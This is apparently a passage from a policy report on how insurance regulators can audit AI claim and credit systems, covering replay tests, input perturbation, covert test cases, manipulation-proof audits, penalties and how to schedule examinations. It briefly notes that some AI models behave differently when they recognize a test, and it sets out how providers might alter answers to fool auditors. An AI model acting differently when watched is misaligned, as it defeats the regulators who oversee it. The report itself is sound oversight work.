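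Suppose 400 replays differ from the log, and these checks explain 370 of them. The other 30 could mean that someone altered the log, that the company supplied the wrong model, or that the log omits something the system used. If the log shows a payment but the replay produces a denial, the bank records will show whether the insurer paid.

A perfect match would show that the records are genuine, but not that the decisions were right. All 600 of the insurer's wrong denials would match when replayed, because the preserved system has the same fault. To find errors, the examiner needs a standard from outside the system, such as her own reading of the policy.

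Prices are easier to check because insurers often have to file their rates with the regulator. Insurance Journal's *GEICO Returns $10.5 Million to New Jersey Policyholders* (2026) reports that New Jersey examined the car insurer GEICO after complaints and found, among other violations, that it had charged more than its approved rates. The improper practices affected more than 15,000 policyholders. An examiner who recalculates each price from the approved rates will find such overcharges even if the company's software gives the same price when it is run again.

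### Comparing the result with the customer's letter

If the decision is "pay" in both the replay and the log but the claimant received a refusal letter, an employee may have overruled the system, or the program that writes letters may have picked the wrong template. An override should be recorded with the employee's name and reason. A template fault should affect other letters from the same program. If neither explanation fits, someone may be refusing claims without recording it, and testing the model won't reveal why.

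If the letter refuses payment but bank records show that the insurer paid, the claimant may have won an appeal. The examiner should compare the replay with the first letter rather than the last.

Even when the running system's decision matches the recorded one, the reason in the letter to the applicant may be wrong. American lenders must give rejected applicants reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes examinations of car lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not checked whether their method of selecting reasons was accurate. The examiners told them to test it, and the lenders later reported on their efforts.

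### Changing one input at a time

The examiner can check a reason for a decision by changing only the input it refers to and running the claim again. Suppose she notices that 20 wrong denials all involved photographed repair estimates. She replaces each photograph with a typed copy of the same estimate, and the system now pays 18 of the 20 claims. The photograph format probably caused those 18 denials.

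She should also try this on claims the insurer was right to refuse. If the system starts paying those too, typed estimates may simply make it more likely to pay any claim. She could test the reverse by photographing typed estimates from claims the system paid.

An innocent explanation is that the typist could read a figure that was illegible in the photograph, so the typed version contained new information. The examiner can rule this out by using only photographs that a person can read easily. The fault might also be in the software that extracts text from images rather than in the model. The claimant is owed the money either way, but the insurer needs to know which part to repair.

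A change that doesn't alter the decision is harder to interpret. If a claim was filed late with a photographed estimate, and the system would deny it for either reason, correcting only one leaves the denial in place, so the examiner has to correct both. She should also avoid impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience, because the system's response to them is weak evidence of how it treats real customers.

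An examiner testing a credit score that uses several personal characteristics would change each one separately and then several together, because their combination can also affect the result. In Finland in 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* explains that the company's score used gender, age, language, place of residence and their combined effect, without assessing his own finances. A tribunal ruled in 2018 that this was direct multiple discrimination and ordered a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that the ombudsman also ordered the company to explain the logic of the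 decision to the applicant.

### Systems whose answers vary

Models that generate text often give different answers to the same input because they choose words partly at random, so a single replay that disagrees with the log proves little. The examiner should replay the case with the original instructions, any documents the system retrieved and, if the company stored it, the original random seed, which is the number that fixes those random choices. Answers may still vary if the model runs on a supplier's servers.

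If the system can decide the same claim differently from one run to the next, an examiner can run each claim 20 times and count the denials. If the log shows a denial but all 20 runs result in payment, she can be 95 percent confident that the preserved system would deny the claim less than 14 percent of the time. One such claim could be due to chance, but 50 would suggest that the company preserved the wrong version or that an input is missing.

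An examiner can also compare the total number of denials in the log with the number the system would be expected to produce. Suppose the system denies each of 1,000 similar claims in about 15 percent of runs. The log should contain about 150 denials, give or take 22. A log with 300 would not match the preserved system, even though each denial looks possible on its own.

If the log does show about 150 denials, the records match the running system, but those claimants still lost money because of a random choice. Most of them would have been paid if the system had run their claims again. The examiner should ask why the insurer lets a claim depend on one run.

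Testing the effect of a changed input also takes repeated runs. If the system denies a claim in 18 of 20 runs with a photograph and 3 of 20 with a typed estimate, the format clearly matters. If the counts are 11 and 8, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between denial rates of 55 and 40 percent, the examiner would need about 170 runs of each version. She should compare decisions and stated facts, since harmless differences in wording would make almost every letter look like a mismatch.

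### Test cases that look like ordinary ones

A replay tests only the preserved copy. To find out how the live system treats people now, the examiner has to submit new cases through the channel that customers use, and the cases should not be identifiable as tests. This is fairly easy for insurance quotes or job applications. An insurance claim requires a policy, so a few people at the company may have to help set one up and cancel any payment afterwards.

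Some AI models behave differently when they recognize a test. That is a good reason to use real past cases, which the system decided before anyone planned to test it. The examiner can also make new test cases from past ones by changing only names, dates and other identifying details.

Suppose an examiner submits copies of six wrongly denied claims and the system pays them all. The insurer may have repaired the fault since the denials, and the update log should give the date. She should also check what happened to real customers' claims that week. If the system was still denying 60 percent of those in the same class, the chance of six payments in a row would be only about 1 in 240. The test claims may have taken a different route through the insurer's software, perhaps because new policies go to a separate team. If she finds no such reason, the insurer may be treating the regulator differently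 from its customers.

A denied test case can also be misleading, because an invented claimant has no credit or claims history and a fraud check might reasonably stop the claim. The examiner can avoid this by using a test identity with an ordinary history.

### What the auditor knows beforehand

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study how an auditor can protect herself when the company knows which questions come from her. They give her a private collection of cases with known correct answers, and she flags the company if its answers are wrong more often than she would expect from an honest system. They assume that her expectations are accurate enough that she never flags an honest company.

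Researchers measured how much two groups could differ in their share of favorable answers without an auditor detecting it. One set of tests used 2018 census data from Minnesota to predict who had a job, comparing people by race. Another used photographs of celebrities, comparing them by gender. Differences of 10 to 20 percentage points could stay hidden, depending on how many errors the auditor accepted. When the task was to recognize a smile, the hidden difference shrank to almost nothing as the auditor increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. In the other tests, some hidden difference remained at 5,000 cases.

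Recognizing a smile is easy, so honest models make few errors and extra errors are easy to notice. The method should therefore work better for claims on which experienced examiners nearly always agree than for close calls.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the collection offers no protection if the company knows what the auditor expects. This limits the value of complaint letters, because the insurer knows who complained. The department would do better to ask randomly chosen claimants for their letters and keep their names confidential. If an insurer's replay results were wrong for 2 percent of claims, 50 such letters would have a 64 percent chance of exposing at least one discrepancy, and 150 would have a 95 percent chance.

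### Hiding which answers count

The auditor can also hide which cases she checks. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), she and the company first agree on a large set of cases, and the company commits to an answer for every one. She then fetches the answers to a random part of the set using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps a database's owner from learning which entries someone fetches. Retrieval takes about a millisecond for a small database.

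Secrecy matters because a few answers can change the result. In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, two altered answers are enough to shift the measured difference by one percentage point. To catch alterations, the auditor includes some verification cases, for which she already knows the system's true answer. Her chance of detecting at least one altered answer is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

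Here m/n is the share of answers that the company altered, k is the number of verification cases, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognize one of them. Godinot and colleagues applied the formula to three datasets, for a company that wants to conceal half of the difference between two groups. With 50 verification cases, the auditor's chances were:

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary audit | Hidden selection |
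|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The method does worst on the social media posts because the initial difference was tiny and one group made up only 8 percent of the cases. Stratified sampling would improve the auditor's chances.

These figures come from the formula, not from audits of real companies, and the improvement assumes a company that wants to be fairly sure of passing. If the company accepted even odds of passing, the chance of finding an altered answer in the first dataset would stay at about 68 percent. But it would also fail the fairness test about half the time, so the auditor would catch it in roughly 84 percent of audits.

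Both sides know the full set of cases, so a good result is weak evidence of how the system handles other kinds of cases. For an insurer, last year's 50,000 claims would be a suitable set, and the examiner could use claimants' letters for verification.

### What a finite audit can certify

An audit covers a limited number of cases, and the company may change its system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, prove how much worse the difference between two groups could become while the system still gives the same answers on every audited case. In the worst case, the increase is at least

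(N − B) ÷ s

B is the number of audited cases, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people for whom a different decision would widen the difference. Suppose a lender decides on 5,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves 60 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. The first group has 2,000 refusals and the second has 2,500 approvals, so N is 4,500. The difference could still grow by 80 percentage points after an audit of 500 cases, and by 50 points after an audit of 2,000.

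This assumes a model flexible enough to give any pattern of answers. Verma and colleagues also tested logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and neural networks on data about students, German borrowers and criminal defendants. The increases were smaller than the worst case and shrank as the audit grew, but they didn't disappear.

The result is a good reason to distrust a certificate earned before a company started using a system. It is a much smaller problem for an examiner who samples past decisions, because the insurer can't change letters it has already sent.

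### Timing the human reviewers

If the insurer says a person checks every denial, the examiner can compare that claim with the times reviewers opened and closed each file. A reviewer who approves 400 denials in an hour spends nine seconds on each on average, which is too little time to read a repair estimate and a policy.

A reviewer who enters an approval within seconds may have read the file earlier that day or in another program. Some claims also take only seconds to review, for example when the policy had expired before the accident. Long times can mislead too, since the clock may keep running while the reviewer is at lunch. The examiner should therefore check which documents the reviewer opened and when.

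An average review time doesn't show whether reviewers spend longer on long or complicated files, so the examiner should check this. If a two-page claim and a 40-page claim both take nine seconds, reviewers are probably not reading either.

The examiner can test reviewers more directly by putting past wrong denials back into their queue with new names and dates. If they uphold all ten of ten such denials, she can be 95 percent confident that they catch fewer than 26 percent of such errors. She should first make sure that the reviewers had the authority and the documents to reverse the decision. If they didn't, the fault lies with the company's procedures rather than its staff.

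### What each level of access can establish

An examiner who can only submit queries will learn how the system responds but not how the company came to choose it. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, analyze what auditors can detect with different kinds of access:

| The examiner has | What she can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and past outputs | Whether the company's account is consistent | Whether the model it describes produced the outputs |
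| Permission to submit queries | How the system treats the cases she tries | Whether anyone edited the model by hand after training |
| Training data and code | Whether retraining gives the same model, which would expose such edits | Whether the company picked this model to get a particular answer |
| A selection plan written beforehand | Whether the company chose the model as it had planned | Whether the plan was any good |

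The history of model selection matters because equally accurate models can produce different decisions about the same person. Chou and colleagues trained thousands of models on public datasets and kept those whose prediction error was within 1 percent of a reference model's. At least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision for 12.8 percent of 1,899 applicants for home-equity credit and 48.5 percent of 200 German loan applicants. Requiring the models to do well on several measures lowered these figures to 9.3 and 35 percent. The figures count every applicant whose decision was reversed by at least one model, so any single replacement model would reverse fewer decisions.

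An insurer therefore shouldn't answer a disputed denial by running the claim through a newer model, even if that model is just as accurate. Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions of their models, so that each decision can be checked with the model that made it.

They also reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards in fields including insurance, hiring and credit. Regulators or courts can often request tests, data or code, but none of these fields requires companies to write down a selection plan in advance. An examiner can still ask which other models the company or its supplier considered, how each performed on each class of claim, and who made the choice. If the insurer rejected an equally accurate model that made fewer errors in the unusual class, it may have had a good reason, such as cost or speed. Emails and test reports from the time would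 be better evidence of that reason than an explanation written for the examiner.

### Two regulators that investigated credit decisions

CFPB examiners reviewed credit card companies' models, some of which used machine learning, and built their own versions of them. They found that Black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often and received worse pricing than white applicants. Their analysis suggested that how the lenders had developed or used the models contributed to some of the differences.

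The examiners tested whether any model that predicts default equally well would produce the same differences, as a lender could argue. They used open-source software to search for alternatives without changing the lender's credit strategy, learning algorithm or external configuration variables. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the differences meaningfully while predicting about as well. They told the lenders to search for less discriminatory models themselves and to document the business needs that each model served. The lenders had begun to do so by January 2025.

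This is good evidence that examiners can do more than read a company's description of its model. But the CFPB didn't name the lenders or publish the size of the improvements, so outsiders can't judge how much applicants stood to gain. The exercise also compared groups and didn't establish whether any particular refusal was wrong.

After customers accused Goldman Sachs of giving women worse terms on the Apple Card, the New York State Department of Financial Services examined both groups and individuals. One man had reported on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. According to the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), it analyzed nearly 400,000 applications using regression, a statistical method that can compare applicants with similar credit characteristics. It found similar outcomes for comparable men and women and no evidence of unlawful discrimination,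 but it criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

The department also had the bank explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. The bank cited factors such as credit scores, income and missed payments, and its explanations appeared consistent with its policy. But the department does not report replaying the applications to confirm those explanations. The bank had raised the credit limits of two women within days of the public complaints, so anyone replaying their applications would have needed the original records.

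Some couples who shared their finances had different credit histories, for instance because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. Regression can show whether such differences explain the pattern across thousands of applicants. The department could have tested whether the mortgage explained one woman's credit limit by adding it to her recorded application and running the model again.

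## Using few examiners well

No insurance department could run all of these tests on every company it licenses. In 2020, the departments of the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and five territories together employed the equivalent of 207.5 full-time market conduct examiners and had another 41.1 on contract, according to NAIC's *Insurance Department Resources Report* (2021). They completed 396 examinations of market conduct alone and 138 that also covered solvency. The average department licensed 1,465 insurers. If each examination covered one insurer in one state, departments would need about 150 years to examine every insurer once. Many licensed companies sell little in a given state, but a department still can't examine more than a minority of its insurers in any one year.

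The pandemic may have lowered these numbers. The totals for 2021, also a pandemic year, were slightly lower, at 385 and 128, according to AgentSync's *5 Key Findings from the NAIC Insurance Department Resources Report*.

### Who the examiners are

California, New York and Missouri employed 40 percent of the staff examiners, while 23 of the 56 jurisdictions employed none. Some of those 23 still completed examinations. Florida completed 43, presumably by using its analysts. Delaware had two examiners on its staff and 13 on contract. Only 11 jurisdictions completed 12 or more examinations of market conduct alone, and 26 completed none.

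Connecticut's seven examiners completed 57 examinations while Missouri's 26 examiners completed 17, so departments seem to mean different things by an examination. More recent figures are patchy. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *5 Year Historical Summary of Market Conduct Examinations Completed by Calendar Year* shows between three and 11 examinations a year from 2019 to 2023. New Hampshire filled some long-vacant posts and then completed its highest number of examinations in a decade, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New Hampshire Insurance Department 2024 Annual Report* (2024).

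Much less is known about whether these people could test an AI system. NAIC's survey has no job category for AI specialists. Information technology staff made up 4.1 percent of department employees, and most of them probably maintain their departments' own computers. The 259 actuaries on staff may be more help, since they outnumber the market conduct examiners and are used to statistical models.

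Other regulators are also short of inspectors, even where the law limits the time between inspections. According to the Senate Aging Committee's *Casey Unveils New Report Detailing Nursing Home Oversight Crisis*, a 2023 US Senate investigation found that 32 state agencies had vacancies in at least 20 percent of their nursing home inspector posts, and that one home in nine had gone two years without its annual inspection. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported a vacancy rate of 83 percent in Kentucky.

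The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose examiners once built their own versions of lenders' models, has chosen to conduct fewer examinations. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews* (2026) reports that the bureau planned fewer than 70 in 2026, all of them remote. Orrick's *CFPB reportedly set to resume virtual examinations* (2026) compares this with an average of more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024, though an event may be less than a full examination. The CFPB has also promised companies that examiners will stop "demanding expansive information they do not need", but replaying a lender's decisions takes a lot of information. A remote examiner also can't sit beside the people who review those decisions.

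The EU AI Act requires member states to give their authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, but it doesn't specify a number.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a department oversees 240 companies and has time for 12 examinations a year. If it chooses at random, each company faces a 5 percent chance of an examination in any year. Suppose also that a company can earn $2 million a year by knowingly leaving a fault in its AI system. If it cares only about money, it will fix the fault when

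penalty > yearly gain ÷ (chance of an examination × chance that the examination detects the fault)

| Examiners detect the fault | Chance of getting caught each year | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 5% | $40 million |
| Half the time | 2.5% | $80 million |
| One time in four | 1.25% | $160 million |
| Four times in 100 | 0.2% | $1 billion |

The chance in the last row is realistic, because a first sample from all of the hypothetical insurer's claims would lead to a second about that often. If the examiner samples only denied claims, she will almost always take a second sample. Sampling this way costs nothing and cuts the necessary penalty from about $1 billion to little more than $40 million, while doubling the number of examiners would only halve the penalty.

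Actual penalties are far smaller than $40 million. Insurance departments collected a total of $190.6 million in fines and penalties in 2020, less than the sum of five $40 million penalties. The Delaware Department of Insurance's *2025 Annual Year In Review* (2026) lists ten completed examinations and a little over $1.8 million in penalties, or about $180,000 per examination. The California Department of Insurance's *2025 Annual Report of the Commissioner* (2026) lists one examination-based enforcement action completed in 2025, which required $5 million in payments to policyholders.

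The law often rules out larger fines. The NAIC's model law on unfair claims practices caps the total fine at $250,000, even for flagrant violations. California's insurance code has long allowed up to $5,000 for each unfair act, or $10,000 if it was willful. At the higher rate, 600 wrong denials would cost an insurer $6 million, and the department would have to prove 4,000 wrong denials to reach $40 million. Replay makes it easier to find thousands of identical violations, but the insurer would argue that one software fault is a single act.

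A department can close much of the gap by making the company give back what it gained. If the company has a 5 percent chance of being examined each year, it waits 20 years on average, and by then it has gained $40 million. An order to repay all of it would remove the profit, except for interest earned in the meantime, without any fine. But if the records go back only three years, the department can recover only $6 million, and the fine still has to exceed $34 million. Rules on how long companies must keep their decision records therefore affect deterrence as well as evidence.

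Lawsuits, journalists and employees can also expose a company. If they would reveal the fault in one year out of ten, the combined chance of detection is 14.5 percent and the necessary penalty falls to about $13.8 million, provided the department imposes the same penalty no matter who finds the fault.

Managers who don't know about a fault can't weigh the profits from it against a penalty, but they might look for faults if they could be penalized for missing them. Suppose it costs $20,000 a year to check the denial rate in every class of claim, and one company in ten has a hidden fault. For a company that would fix whatever it found, the check is worth paying for once the penalty exceeds $4 million ($20,000 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1)). The penalty has this effect only if the department penalizes companies for faults they should have found and is lenient with those that find and repair their own.

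### Experiments on choosing whom to inspect

Gandhi and colleagues cite many studies in which more frequent or better targeted inspections improved compliance. The three most useful for this report did not involve insurers or AI, but all used random assignment.

California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. Inspections can evidently help at companies chosen at random, although the study covered only dangerous industries.

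In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied where inspections do the most good, using a federal program that had assigned some workplace inspections at random. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. They used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most, and estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting those. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries, and injuries are much easier to predict than the benefit of an inspection.

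Under the simpler rule, an insurance department would send examiners where the most people are likely to be wrongly refused or overcharged. This is harder for it than for the workplace agency, which had counts of injuries, because nobody counts wrong denials. The department has complaints, but most wrongly denied claimants never complain. Its predictions would improve considerably if it used a data call to collect the denial rate for each class of claim.

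*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives a reason to trust inspectors' own judgment. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator to raise inspections to the required minimum at a random set of factories. Those factories became more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but the regulator did not catch additional extreme polluters or impose additional costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly. Inspectors had already been using their discretion to visit the worst factories, and the regulator largely reserved its penalties for those, so the extra visits mostly went to factories that were unlikely to be penalized.

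Random inspections reduced injuries in California but hardly reduced pollution in Gujarat, probably because the consequences of violations differed. An insurance department that doubled its examinations but kept closing them with small fines might well have as little effect as the Gujarat inspections did.

### Why a few examinations should be random

The California Department of Insurance generally examines insurers at fixed intervals and uses complaint totals as one of its main criteria for scheduling. The ten insurers with the most closed complaints in 2025 had between 773 and 2,003 each. The department had examined each of the ten within the previous three years or planned to within the next two. Using complaint totals is a reasonable way to reach the companies with the most unhappy customers. But an insurer that counts its own complaints can guess roughly when examiners will come, and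 the hypothetical insurer, with 26 complaints, would be far below the top ten.

Suppose that 24 of the 240 companies have a serious fault. Complaints and other warning signs point to 36 companies, and 12 of those are faulty. The other 12 faulty companies are among the 204 that look fine. If every examination finds the fault when there is one, the department can expect these results:

| Use of the 12 examinations | Faulty companies found in a year |
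|---|---|
| All at random | 1.2 |
| All at companies with warning signs | 4.0 |
| Nine with warning signs, three others at random | 3.2 |

Moving three examinations to randomly chosen companies means finding almost one fewer faulty company a year, but it lets the department learn how many faults its warning signs miss. If it examined only the 36, it would see that a third of them were faulty and might conclude that its method worked well, without discovering that half of the faulty companies were elsewhere. New York City made a similar mistake when it took a lack of complaints about hiring tools as reassurance. Any formula the department fitted to its own past examinations would have the same blind spot.

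A single department would be slow to learn this from three examinations a year. Its chance of finding at least one of the 12 overlooked companies is about 17 percent in the first year and 60 percent over five years. If 20 similar departments each did three examinations and pooled their results, the chance that at least one of them would find such a company would be about 97 percent in a single year. The departments would need to choose and grade files in the same way, and insurers complain that they don't do this now.

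The random share does little to deter misconduct by itself. A company with warning signs faces a 25 percent chance of an examination each year, so a penalty of $8 million is enough to offset a $2 million gain. For the other 204 companies, the chance is about 1.5 percent, so the penalty would have to be $136 million. Still, if the department examined only companies with warning signs, a company could eliminate its risk of examination by keeping its complaints down, for instance by quickly paying anyone who threatened to write to the regulator.

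### A plan for 12 examinations

A data call can reach companies that examiners can't. If it had a 30 percent chance of exposing a fault, and the department always followed up, the penalty needed to outweigh a $2 million gain would fall to $6.7 million at every company. A department could therefore start with a data call to all 240 companies, then use examinations to follow up on the results and check that the companies had answered truthfully. The examiner-weeks below are illustrative guesses.

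| Work | Companies | Examiner-weeks each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly data call on AI decisions | 240 | 0.1 | 24 |
| File samples at companies with warning signs | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| File samples plus tests of the running system | 3 | 24 | 72 |
| Random companies on secret dates | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| All work | | | 216 |

At 44 working weeks a year, this would occupy about five people. The average jurisdiction had 4.4 examiners in 2020, counting contractors, so a typical department, which also has ordinary examinations to do, could not quite staff the plan. The guesses could be far off. CFPB examinations used to take eight weeks, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB examiners to read humility pledge when they begin exams* (2025), and a nursing home inspection occupies up to five people for about a week. If American insurance examiners had done nothing but examinations in 2020, the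 examinations would have averaged about 20 examiner-weeks each.

Half a day per company is enough for the data call only if the call has few columns, software does the first comparison, and analysts investigate unusual results. An insurer with an unusually high denial rate in one class of claim would go straight onto the list of companies whose denied claims will be sampled.

The department should conduct its three tests of running systems where a fault would affect the most people, often at a supplier with many customers. If the 240 insurers share 40 systems, examining 12 different systems in a year would cover 30 percent of the systems with visits to only 5 percent of the companies. The department would then have to ask the other companies using those systems whether they run the same version with the same settings, and have them check their own decisions.

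A computer should draw the three random companies and their examination dates, and as few people as possible should see the list. A company that has just been examined goes back into the draw, so unlike a nursing home, it can never be sure that another examination isn't coming soon. In states that require 60 days' notice, the date of the notice letter should be kept secret. Where the law allows it, examiners should arrive on site unannounced. They should also check some rows of the company's data call response against its decision records, because the whole plan depends on the accuracy of those responses.

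Most of this is ordinary examination work. If an AI specialist spent six weeks on each of the three system tests, she would be busy for 18 weeks a year, so two departments could share her. Departments could also use contractors, as many already do for other work. Language models could also read all 5,600 of the hypothetical insurer's denied claims and pass the doubtful ones to an examiner. But AI agents were often unreliable at similar work in the OpenAI investigation, so the examiner should also read a random sample of the denials the models didn't pass on.

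### The case against the plan

Handling complaints recovers far more money than examinations do, which is the best argument for spending the time elsewhere. In 2025, California's department recovered about $319 million for consumers through complaints and examinations together, and only $6.5 million (2 percent) came from examinations and the enforcement that followed. A department with five spare people might do more immediate good by having them handle complaints. However, the money recovered through complaints goes to the people who complained. In the hypothetical insurer's case, that would probably have been six of the 600 claimants, while an examination that traced the fault could reach them all.

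Random selection is also hard on companies that have done nothing to attract attention. They may have to pay for the examination, and at an assumed $150 an hour, 16 examiner-weeks would cost nearly $100,000. The department could pay for the random examinations itself, which would be fairer, but it would then be tempted to drop them whenever its budget was tight.

An emergency can also disrupt a fixed plan. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, California's department had to deal with tens of thousands of displaced families, and its direct investigations had returned $158 million to consumers by April 2026. Any sensible regulator would take examiners off random examinations during such an emergency. Random examinations would probably be the first work cut in any busy year, since nobody outside the department would notice their absence.

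The split between nine targeted examinations and three random ones is a guess. Gujarat's inspectors knew which factories were worst, and a department with equally good information would waste most of its random visits. But those inspectors could measure chimney emissions. Until departments can measure wrong decisions as directly, they have less reason to trust their own judgment about which systems to target. After a few years, they could compare the two groups. If random examinations found serious faults nearly as often as targeted ones, the warning signs used to choose targets would be close to worthless, and the department should change them.

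The plan would also miss some faults for decades. If the hypothetical insurer's fault affected only photographed estimates, which no column in the data call identified, the insurer would look like the other 203 companies without warning signs. With three random examinations a year among 204 companies, it would wait 68 years on average to be examined. Adding a column to the data call would probably help its claimants more than adding several examiners, but someone would first have to think of the column. The idea would most likely come from a file at another company, which is a good reason for departments to tell each other what caused each fault they find, as well as how many errors they counted.
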